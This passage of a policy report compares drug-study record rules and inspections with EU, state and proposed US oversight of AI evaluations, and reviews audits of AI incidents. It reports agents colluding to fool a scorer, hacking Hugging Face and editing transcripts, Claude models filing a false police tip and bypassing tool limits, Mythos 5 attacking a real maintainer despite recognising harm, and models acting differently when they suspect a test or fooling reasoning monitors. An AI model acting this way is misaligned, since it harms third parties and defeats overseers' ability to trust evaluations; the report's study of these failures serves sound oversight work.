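The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission and finished in July 2025, is more specific. It is voluntary, but a developer that does not follow it has to show the Commission another adequate way of obeying the law. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part on the most capable models. By the time a developer releases such a model, it must give the AI Office a Model Report containing:

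- all evaluation results relevant to understanding the model's systemic risks
- how the developer ran and scored each test, and how it tried to bring out the model's full abilities
- at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation
- any other transcript that matters for understanding a risk

Five transcripts are enough to show an official what the test looked like, but far too few for an audit. If someone had altered 10 of the 200 transcripts, a random sample of five would include an altered one about 23 percent of the time, compared with 81 percent for a sample of 30. The developer also draws the sample, so the AI Office has to trust that it was random. The office may ask for more samples later.

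Under the Code, developers must keep a detailed description of their evaluations, including the results, for at least ten years after the model goes on the market. Part 58 lets a drug laboratory discard its records much sooner, but those records include the raw data, while the Code's ten-year rule does not mention transcripts. A developer could therefore follow that rule, delete its transcripts after a year, and be unable to supply more samples.

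The duty to report all relevant results should stop a developer from running ten evaluations and reporting only the most reassuring one. But the Code has no equivalent of GLP's master schedule, so the AI Office has no list of evaluations to compare with the report. A developer acting in good faith may also send an interim report first and the full one up to 15 business days later, by which time the public may have been using the model for three weeks.

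The Code also requires developers to have outside evaluators test the model, unless it is similar to one already judged safe or the developer searched early and found nobody qualified. The developer must give the evaluators adequate access, information and time, and the Code suggests at least 20 business days for most tests. The developer must not store or analyse the evaluators' test runs without permission. However, the Code leaves a lot of room for argument about what access is "adequate".

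### What the Commission may demand

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026, a year after they began to apply. The EU amended other parts of the Act that summer, in a package called the Digital Omnibus, but did not delay these powers.

Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission request a developer's documentation and any additional information it needs to assess compliance. The request must set a deadline and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. This wording seems broad enough to cover evaluation transcripts, a list of excluded attempts, and computing logs that would show whether a developer that reported 200 attempts had started 230.

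If that information is insufficient, the AI Office may evaluate the model under Article 92 of the EU AI Act. It may also do so to investigate a systemic risk, especially after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. In either case, the office must first consult the board of national representatives that advises on the Act.

Neither article mentions entering offices, searching computers or interviewing staff. The AI Office can ask about internal testing in a "structured dialogue" with the company, and the company's lawyers may supply the information the Office requests. An FDA inspector who finds an odd entry can ask the technician who wrote it, while an EU official would have to send the company a question and wait for an answer.

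The European Commission's powers to run its own tests are much stronger. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, lets the Commission demand access to a model, including its weights, its source code, the computers that host it, and the ability to inspect and modify the system while it runs. The Commission may ask for every level of access that the developer's own employees have, and the developer must not impose limits that would seriously hinder the evaluation.

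Officials with this access could check that customers get the version the developer tested. They could repeat the hacking test 2,000 times and give the model an hour per attempt instead of ten minutes. It is less clear whether access to the host computers would include old logs from the developer's evaluations, because the regulation is about access to a model for a new test.

The Commission may also require the developer to switch off logging of what officials do with the model. This prevents the developer from learning the test questions and training a later model on them. But it also leaves the Commission with the only record of its test. If the developer disputes the result, officials will need complete transcripts and settings to defend it, so they should keep their own evaluation records as carefully as they expect developers to.

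The Commission may appoint outside experts to run these tests. When it judges their independence, it must consider shared ownership or staff and any contracts with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. The developer may object to an expert in writing. Experts must protect trade secrets and maintain adequate security, which is very important for anyone handling a model's weights.

A developer that refuses access or gives misleading information risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. The Commission generally has five years to impose the fine, though each step in an investigation restarts the period, up to about ten years in total. The Commission can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. In urgent cases, if there is a risk of serious damage and initial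 evidence of a violation, it can keep the model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

In a note on its new powers, the European Commission calls technical discussions with developers its "first tool of choice" and says it may use the powers where those discussions are not enough. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter thought the AI Office needed far more staff and recommended expanding its safety unit to 100 people. They also asked for a channel through which employees of AI companies could report problems anonymously. Insiders exposed the frauds at Craven and Cetero, so such a channel could partly make up for the lack of inspections.

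### State laws and the bills in Congress

California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a report that summarises their assessments of catastrophic risk. They may redact trade secrets but must keep the full text for five years. They must also report serious incidents to the state. The law does not provide for inspections or require developers to keep transcripts.

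The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 went further. It would have required developers to record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and to keep those records for as long as the model was in use plus five years. The governor signed the act that December, after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law. Illinois also has a frontier AI law, SB 315.

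Congress may override much of this. A bipartisan draft of June 2026 would have blocked state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In July, Representatives Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, a separate bill based on part of that draft. It would require developers to publish model cards, report incidents and undergo independent audits, with heavier duties for larger companies (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). OpenAI supports the audits (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). But by mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

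Germer (2026) raises an objection to the FRONTIER Act from the accounting profession that a GLP inspector would recognize. *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* argues that oversight begins too late unless companies make records as they do the work and someone truly independent verifies them. An auditor who arrives after a model's release can check only the records the developer happened to keep.

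### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that the AI developer Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises its main terms. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess each developer and its most advanced models. The developer could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results. If they found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill, they would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment.

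Under the bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's control. An Anthropic spokesperson called the bill's contents "sensible policies" that the company had advocated since June.

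Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, compares Anthropic's draft bill with the FRONTIER Act. Both would require outside evaluators, but under Anthropic's the evaluators would need no licence, could certify themselves and would have no official standards to meet. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that these evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and "least bothersome" audits.

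The history of contract laboratories supports Bullock. When Monsanto asked IBT to soften a conclusion about PCBs, IBT had a reason to agree even if its fee did not depend on the result, because Monsanto was a large client. An AI evaluator paid a fixed fee would also know that the developer could hire someone else next year. GLP addresses this problem by letting officials inspect the contract laboratory, whoever pays it. Inspecting an AI evaluator's records would be more useful than banning results-based fees.

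Critics also objected that the draft would make it hard to stop a dangerous model. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, pointed out that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model in use. The draft would also override many state laws on frontier AI and prevent states from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

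One reasonable argument for involving a court is that officials who can block a product on their own authority can abuse that power. Hashim thinks Anthropic was protecting itself from a government that had already targeted it, and also approves of the draft's provisions on companies' security, models that escape containment, and AI that automates AI research. But a court can judge an imminent danger only if someone brings it good evidence, and the draft relies on unvetted evaluators to provide that evidence. After the backlash, Anthropic's head of federal affairs called the wording on state laws "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that advocates complained the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop.

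A law could also place evaluators permanently in the developer's offices, where they could see things that an FDA inspector who visits every two years would miss. They could watch an evaluation start, notice when someone stopped it early and ask why. But they might come to think of the developer's staff as colleagues. Their value would depend on who employed them and whether they could report a problem without the developer's permission.

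### How the powers compare

| Power | FDA, for animal safety studies | EU, for the most capable AI models | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to keep raw records | Yes, for a limited period after approval or submission | Descriptions and results for ten years under the voluntary Code, with only samples of transcripts in the report | No, but developers must keep the full text of redacted reports for five years |
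| Inspection without notice | Yes, the normal practice at commercial laboratories | None in Articles 91 and 92 | None |
| Access to live systems | Yes, to any system that holds or processes the study's records | Yes, up to the level of the developer's own staff, to evaluate the model | None |
| Right to rerun the test | Rarely used, since the FDA usually has the sponsor repeat a doubtful study | Yes, by officials or outside experts | None |
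| Protection of trade secrets | Inspectors may read them but not publish them | Officials and experts must keep them confidential | Developers may black them out of published reports |
| Rejection of bad data | Yes, which can prevent or undo an approval | No approval to refuse, but officials can run their own test | No procedure, though false statements about catastrophic risk are illegal |
| Penalties | Disqualification, loss of approval, prosecution | Up to 3 percent of turnover or EUR 15 million, and restriction, withdrawal or recall | Up to $1 million per violation |

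The EU's right to rerun a test gives it an advantage over the FDA, because AI evaluations are much quicker to repeat than rat studies. But rerunning a test doesn't fully replace an inspection, since a different result won't show whether the developer hid anything.

### Why approval makes records matter

A drug company can't sell a new drug until the FDA approves it. If inspectors find that a study is unreliable, the agency can refuse to count it without proving that the drug is dangerous or that anyone lied. The company must then repeat the study or give up on selling the drug in the US.

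Most AI developers can release a model without anyone's permission. AI sold as a medical device is an exception, and China requires companies to file a security assessment before offering many generative AI services to the public. In the EU and the United States, developers normally put a general-purpose model on sale once they decide it is safe enough. A regulator who doubts the developer's evaluation then has to act against a product people are already using, as the FDA did with naproxen.

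The difference also changes how much a company can lose by keeping poor records. Suppose a company with EUR 40 billion in annual turnover has a new model that will bring in EUR 1 billion a month. If it needed approval and had to spend six months repeating a badly recorded evaluation, it would lose EUR 6 billion in sales. Under the AI Act, the largest possible fine would be EUR 1.2 billion. If the company put its chance of being caught at one in ten, the expected fine would be at most EUR 120 million. Having to withdraw the model would cost far more than the fine, so the company's incentive to keep good records depends largely on whether it believes the Commission would order a withdrawal.

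### The case for and against requiring approval

An approval requirement would put the burden of proof on the developer, which knows most about the model and controls the records. It would also discourage developers from refusing to cooperate, because the regulator could withhold approval. Approval before release matters most for models whose weights the developer publishes, because nobody can recall every copy.

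The best-known study of the idea is cautious. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell examined it in *An FDA for AI?* (2024), before the EU's powers took effect. They define approval regulation as a government licence that depends at least partly on required experiments. They found several respects in which it fits AI badly:

- It is hard to say what the product is.
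- Nobody knows all the harms to look for.
- The risks may spread from one system or user to others.
- Many different companies help to build and deploy a single AI product.

Carpenter and Ezell thought that better tests and experience with other kinds of AI regulation could overcome some of these problems with approval.

The product being regulated is still harder to define for AI than for drugs. A pill stays the same after approval, but a developer may retrain a model, change its filters or give it new tools every few weeks. The 2025 Code partly addresses this by letting a developer treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than an older one if it scores no higher on relevant tests, raises no materially new risk scenario and has no known differences that would increase the risk. Approval of a generic drug similarly relies on the original drug's safety studies. But the Code's approach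 works only if the tests are sensitive enough to detect a new danger.

Knowing what to test for is difficult under any regulation based on evaluations. Approval could make the problem worse by officially endorsing a weak test, as critics accused regulators of doing with BPA. But officials can already name some abilities worth testing, such as hacking and helping to make biological weapons, and they can refuse a model that fails those tests without having a complete list of harms.

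A more practical objection is that reviews may be too slow. A model may be out of date within months, so a long review could keep the safest version of a product off the market while people went on using an older one. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, opens *Policy on the AI Exponential* by comparing slow political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello. Reviews would also cost a small company proportionally more than a large one, although a law can reduce the burden on smaller developers, as the FRONTIER Act does.

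A requirement tied to sale may also come too late. A drug in a warehouse harms nobody, but a developer can use a dangerous model internally for months before applying to sell it, and during that time the model might escape control or be stolen. To cover this period, a law would have to regulate training and internal use as well as sale.

Chemical regulation suggests a compromise between release without review and full approval. In the United States, a company must notify the EPA at least 90 days before it starts to make a new industrial chemical, and since 2016 it has had to wait for the agency's decision. But the law does not require a standard set of safety tests first, and many notices include little test data. A waiting period for AI would have the same weakness unless the developer had to hand over its evaluation records when the period began.

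## What audits and reruns of AI evaluations have found

Outsiders have examined a small number of AI evaluations in depth, mostly with the developer's consent. An FDA inspector can demand a laboratory's records, but an AI auditor usually works under a private contract, and the developer can influence the audit's timing and scope and what the auditor publishes. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) criticises this arrangement and proposes a way to grade audits.

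### How far an auditor has to trust the company

The proposal has four "AI Assurance Levels" (AALs), which indicate how much confidence readers can have in the auditor's conclusions, not how safe the company is. That confidence depends largely on how much the auditor had to take on trust.

| Level | Reliance on the company's word | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Heavy, and the auditor can speak mainly about one system | The best current practice, and the proposed minimum for models within about a year of the most advanced |
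| AAL-2 | Less, because the auditor sees more unpublished information and examines the whole company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Less again, because the auditor takes fewer assumptions for granted | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | So little that the auditor can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Brundage and colleagues think the top two assurance levels need both new technology and new ways of organising an audit. FDA inspections would not meet AAL-4, since the agency's lead inspector visited Cetero repeatedly while its chemists were falsifying records. Drug regulation has therefore worked for decades with less certainty than AAL-4 would require.

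The proposal also addresses two weaknesses of GLP. FDA inspectors aim to return every two years, but a developer can change a model within days. The proposal therefore recommends that audit findings include their assumptions and lapse automatically when those assumptions stop being true. To keep companies from choosing a lenient auditor, Brundage and colleagues want standard contracts, disclosure of financial ties and a body that audits the auditors and can revoke their accreditation.

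Internal audit is the closest equivalent within a company to GLP's quality assurance unit. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to AI developers. Internal auditors report directly to the board rather than to managers, which matters when managers already know that data are false, as they did at IBT. The EU's Code of Practice also requires developers to make the board or an equivalent body responsible for assurance, but it doesn't specify who should carry it out.

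Gomez and colleagues distinguish audits of the model, of the systems around it and of the company's decision-making. An audit of the model might check whether a hacking test measures real ability. Findings about the model go out of date fastest, because developers release a major model about every 110 days, which means more than three releases between annual audits. An audit of the surrounding systems would check whether the logs capture what happened. Those systems change less often, and auditing them matters more for evaluation records.

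They favour a mixed team, with a chief auditor on staff and outside specialists, because employees can see secret material with less risk of a leak and outsiders are more likely to be independent. Neither proposal includes evidence of how many errors such audits would catch, so the few audits done so far are a better guide.

### METR's six days at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. An agent is a model that does a task by issuing commands to a computer. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and data. OpenAI did not know its agents were hacking the site, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

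OpenAI then invited in METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices. The three investigators had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers.

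These records were good enough to reconstruct the order of events and a likely motive. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, so they looked for ways to fool the automatic scorer. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how the scorer worked.

The investigators also checked whether the records were complete. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out the limits of that selection, OpenAI added a larger set from agents that had used the main message board. The team then picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. It concluded that agents in its collection accounted for well over 95 percent of the activity on the board, though most of the transcripts had small gaps. An inspector would look for deleted runs in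 the same way.

A GLP inspector would have found fault with some of these records. The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no time for each action, so the team had to reconstruct the times and check its method against 20 exact ones that OpenAI retrieved. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the main model, which accounted for about 95 percent of the agents in the attack, so nobody could rerun it, including OpenAI's own researchers. That decision may have been sensible, but a GLP laboratory would have had a reserve sample to test.

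Three people could not read 1,300 transcripts in six days because most were extremely long. They gave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. Its mistakes included leaving a large amount of data out of a draft chart and describing an agent's malicious act too charitably. Wijk and colleagues did not catch the model lying but were not confident that they would have noticed if it had. Planted errors would be a good test of such a model, as they would be of a human inspector.

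The investigation's independence was also limited. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. OpenAI agreed on seven questions with METR and could remove unpublished information from the report. OpenAI also set the period, which ended on 13 July, although agents broke into more of its own systems over the following days. Wijk and colleagues acknowledged that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future influenced some drafting and redaction decisions.

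Readers on the forum LessWrong criticised these terms in a discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*. One argued that nobody should call the report independent, because METR's access to future incidents depends on OpenAI's goodwill. The objection to the scope is hard to answer, since an FDA inspector would be free to pursue a second fraud that happened a week after the first. The redactions seem less damaging, because the investigators stated that, apart from what they noted in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

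### Anthropic's searches of its own transcripts

Anthropic missed an incident when it searched its own test records. On 30 July 2026 it disclosed three cases in which its Claude models had gained access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed a model could have reached the internet. In August, while collecting transcripts for an outside audit that METR had not yet started, it discovered that the search had missed a set of tests with internet access. That set contained a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic reported in September.

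A master schedule would have prevented this only if it recorded how each test ran, rather than how it was planned. In all four cases, the instructions told the model that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass looked for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million, which a Claude model reviewed. The search found the four known incidents and no others as serious. That is encouraging, but four cases are a small test of the search. A search that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6 percent of the time. The known incidents may also have been the easiest to find.

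METR has more generous terms at Anthropic than at OpenAI. The Anthropic agreement initially runs for eight weeks, covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information with the investigators.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) covers milder cases. Claude models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token. They also used link-shortening services to bypass the limits of one of their tools. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact".

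On 18 July, during a test, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out tasks on randomly selected web pages. On a page about an unsolved murder, it used a Philadelphia police form to submit a tip from a witness who did not exist. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not prohibited submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Someone who reviewed the plan before the test might have noticed the omission.

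Anthropic's logs contained the false tip from the start. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that the company found it 72 days later, on 28 September. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The police called the delay unacceptable, though their system had marked the tip as spam and nobody had investigated it. A quality assurance check during the test, as under GLP, might have caught the tip in July. Anthropic has since cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring works.

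### The UK institute's replay

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also had an incident that month. Its *Incident Report* describes a hacking exercise that staff ran 122 times, using several models with access to the live internet. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The institute's security staff noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the incident within about an hour. The first clue came from outside the test's own records, as with the door records at Cetero.

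Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 was responsible for nine of the ten cases, in 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst of these, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted.

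During the attack, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas". Someone who read only the transcript could reasonably conclude that the model had made an honest mistake. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested that explanation by replaying part of the run (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026).

A simulator produced the replies the model would have received, because using the live internet again could have endangered the same people. The team started the rerun just before the model submitted the malicious code. When a transcript grows too long, the model continues from a summary of its earlier work. The team edited this summary to add up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise, or that the internet was real. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns, and separately asked it whether an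 attack would do harm.

With about four of the 16 additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. But it still attacked in every run, even with all 16. When the team also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be roughly 3 to 31 percent, but the instruction clearly did not stop the model reliably.

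Six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked in situations where, if asked, they answered that an attack would do harm. The result depended partly on the question, since just three models showed a clear gap between answers and actions when the team asked only whether the maintainer was real.

In July, Anthropic accepted the innocent explanation for its own incidents, reporting that Claude seemed to believe the targets were simulated. It changed its mind in September after similar partial reruns. Making it clearer to Mythos 5 that the environment was real did not meaningfully change its actions until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based only on what the model wrote.

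The reruns also gave a less favourable result for another Claude model, which Anthropic used only for research. In the original incident, this model stopped its attack after identifying its target as real. When Anthropic restarted it from earlier points in the transcript, it usually continued the attack. The original transcript was accurate, but the outcome it recorded may have been lucky.

### Outside reviews of risk reports

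Developers also publish risk reports, which use the results of many tests to argue that a model is safe enough to use. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* argued that the company's models from summer 2025 posed no significant risk of sabotage, meaning autonomous actions that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. METR reviewed the report in October 2025 and agreed that the risk was very low, but disagreed with parts of the argument. Such a review is closer to an FDA scientist's assessment of an application than to an inspection, because the reviewers mainly judge whether the evidence supports the conclusion.

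Souly, Kirk and colleagues describe the UK institute's own test for sabotage in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*. They had four models act as coding assistants inside an AI laboratory, looked for attempts to sabotage safety research, and confirmed none. However, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 frequently refused to take part in the research, which left fewer results to learn from. If a model refused 40 of 100 tasks and completed the other 60 without sabotage, its true rate of sabotage on the tasks it accepts could still be almost 5 percent.

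A 2026 METR report on risks across the industry documented dozens of incidents at the major developers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation.

These reviews are limited by the quality of the tests they examine. Anthropic admitted in September that its pre-release checks had not led it to expect misconduct as severe as Mythos 5's. It had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real.

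### Models that recognise a test

An AI model may write in its reasoning that a task looks like a test and then act differently, a problem that cancer studies in rats do not have. Järviniemi and colleagues left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of their replay results because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust its behaviour. Claude Opus 5.5 did much better than earlier Claude models, but the team thought this might be partly because it more often suspected that its conduct was being tested.

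This awareness can distort a result in either direction. A model may behave better than it would in ordinary use if it suspects a test of its conduct, or worse than it would towards real people if it thinks its victims are simulated. In Anthropic's simulated version of one incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the 30 percent rate may overstate the danger to a real company.

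Järviniemi and colleagues still advise testers to take such behaviour seriously, because Mythos 5 also described real people as simulated. An auditor can count the runs in which a model mentions a test if the developer has kept the model's reasoning. But the count will be too low if some models recognise the test without mentioning it.

Drug trials partly solve a similar problem by giving some patients a placebo, so that nobody knows who is taking the drug. The equivalent for a model would be an evaluation that looks exactly like ordinary work, and the GPT-6 Astra result suggests that this is becoming harder to achieve.

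### Agents that can reach the records

An agent with access to a computer may also be able to change the record of its own test. METR found that agents had altered parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts it examined. All the alterations it found were small trials and easy to spot, but it could not rule out subtler ones. The agents appeared to be trying to fool the automatic scorer, not human readers, and by 13 July the agents had not found a general way past the scorer. OpenAI reported that by 19 July agents had gained administrator access to the computers that held their messages, which probably let them edit or delete the messages. METR worked from a copy made on 20 July and thought agents were unlikely to have altered it materially.

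GLP guards against careless or dishonest staff, but a dated signature offers little protection when the test subject is an AI agent that can edit the file. Auditors therefore need to compare the transcripts with independent logs that neither the staff nor the agent can alter. Rerunning the test on a better-isolated computer could produce a trustworthy score, but it would not recover the original contents of an altered transcript.

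Even an unaltered transcript can mislead its reader. Anthropic tested monitoring programs that read a model's reasoning after the event, and these programs would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's explanation led them to treat everything as simulated. An auditor who uses AI to read transcripts should therefore have it check the model's actions separately from the model's account of them.

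### Setups and tests that change the score

The setup of a test can change its result even if the records are accurate. In one of Anthropic's four incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target of the exercise. The instructions had not stated which systems were in scope. When Anthropic reran parts of the test with added clues that the attack was unauthorised, the model attacked significantly less often.

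Scores for ability also depend on the setup. Suppose a model scores 70 percent on a test with the standard setup and 95 percent with tools adapted to that model. Both scores would be correct, but the standard setup is better for comparing models, while the adapted one better shows what this model can do with suitable tools. For a test of hacking ability, the higher score would usually matter more, because criminals will adapt their tools to the model. An auditor who only checked that the 70 percent matched the transcripts would miss that the model can score 95 percent with adapted tools.

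SWE-bench Verified shows how a test can fail even if its records are sound. In this once-popular test, a model fixes bugs in real software, and automatic checks test whether each fix works. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026), OpenAI announced in February 2026 that the test had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems during training, and many of the automatic checks that OpenAI examined rejected correct fixes. Seeing problems in training raises scores and faulty checks lower them, so a reader could not tell whether a particular score was too high or too low.

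A study audit would have found nothing wrong, because the transcripts, verdicts and totals could all agree with one another. Rerunning the same checks would have reproduced the same mistakes. To find them, someone had to examine the rejected repairs to see whether they worked.

ExploitGym has a related fault. It estimates that agents cannot break into 30 to 40 percent of its target programs by the intended route. If the true figure were 35 percent, a perfect and honest agent would score 65 percent, and an honest agent that scored 50 percent would have solved about 77 percent of the solvable tasks.

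Impossible tasks can also change how agents behave. At OpenAI, the agents that looked for ways to cheat usually had tasks with no legitimate solution. According to Cyber Daily, the UK institute had also set up its exercise incorrectly, with no apparent solution, and thought this had pushed the models towards more extreme methods. Testers could prevent much of this by solving every task themselves before giving it to a model and keeping the solutions in the evaluation record.

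### The cost of a rerun, and when it is worth paying

In toxicology, regulators audit first because an audit takes days and a repeat study may take years. With AI, a rerun may be cheaper than an audit. METR's $400,000 of free computing comes to about $300 for each transcript it examined, including the cost of its experiments. If one attempt at the hypothetical hacking test cost $50, an outsider could repeat all 200 attempts for $10,000, or run 2,000 for $100,000. The larger sum is less than half the 1979 price of a long-term rat study.

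Harder tasks take longer. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents lasted about 10 to 34 hours. But a tester with enough computers could finish 200 attempts of that length within two days by running them all at once.

Access is often a bigger obstacle than money. To repeat a test, an outsider needs the exact version of the model, which METR did not have for most of the agents it investigated. The developer may also have to switch off the safeguards that block dangerous requests. Anthropic found that the safeguards on its Fable 5 model would have blocked its three main incidents, so an outsider who repeated those tests through an ordinary customer account might have seen only the safeguards at work. The UK institute tested models with the safeguards switched off and could read the models' full reasoning.

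Some reruns also need tasks that testers keep private so that developers cannot train models on them. Such training was one of the problems with SWE-bench Verified. Sharing the tasks with an outsider makes a leak more likely. The tester could instead run the test on the outsider's behalf, but the outsider would then have to trust the tester.

A rerun is usually the better way to find out what a model can do, or what it would do in slightly different circumstances. It can show whether a score was due to luck, whether more time would raise it, or whether a clearer warning would have stopped an attack.

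A study audit is better than a rerun for finding out what happened in the original test, especially if the event was rare. Of the 79 UK runs that used models other than Mythos 5, one involved unauthorised action. If that was the true rate, repeating all 79 runs would produce no such action about 37 percent of the time. Repeating Anthropic's web-page test would probably not have led anyone to the false tip in the police's files either, because finding it required reading the original logs.

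The partial reruns at Anthropic and the UK institute needed both a working model and a complete transcript. An AI auditor can restart a model just before a crucial decision and change one piece of evidence, whereas toxicologists can't return a rat to month 14 of a study and change its feed. Such a rerun may take only a few dozen steps, even if the original run lasted 34 hours, but it requires an accurate record of the original run up to the restart point.

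## What mutual acceptance would require for AI evaluations

An AI model can go on sale in dozens of countries on the same day, and each government may want to know whether it is dangerous. If British officials have already tested the model's hacking ability, Japan could rely on their results or run its own test. The OECD system makes this choice easier for chemicals. Its members agreed on test methods and record-keeping rules, each country inspects its own laboratories, and foreign inspectors check how well it does so. Governments have started work on methods and records for AI but have barely begun on inspection.

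Much of the work takes place in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), a group of government institutes that test AI. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. China is not a member. The group started in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It changed its name after a meeting in San Diego in late 2025, when the UK became its coordinator, according to the British press release *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

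### A common method for the simpler tests

In July 2026 the network completed its first common guidance, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It covers tests in which software, often another AI model, grades a model's answers. It leaves out tests of agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of how likely a model is to misbehave, and how to interpret the results. It therefore would not cover the hypothetical hacking test. The network says many of the same practices apply to agents, and it plans to give agents particular attention in its next guidance.

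Even for simple tests, the guidance is much looser than an OECD test guideline. Evaluators choose their own prompts, settings and number of attempts, and explain their choices. The network suggests using 70 to 80 percent of the questions to tune the prompts and the remaining 20 to 30 percent for the published score, so that evaluators don't tune their prompts on the questions that produce the score. But if a test had 200 questions, only 40 to 60 would count toward the score. A score of 50 percent on 50 questions has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way, so two institutes could both follow the guidance and publish quite different scores.

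Evaluators need this freedom because finding out the most a model can do requires adapting the prompt to it. But before accepting a score, a foreign government then needs to know what the evaluator chose, as well as whether the evaluator used the agreed method.

Under the guidance, evaluators should keep full logs of the model's inputs and outputs, and separate logs for any AI grader. They should record the model version, the company that hosted the model, the exact version of the test code, and the settings they tried and discarded. They should also label each log as coming from debugging, development or the final test.

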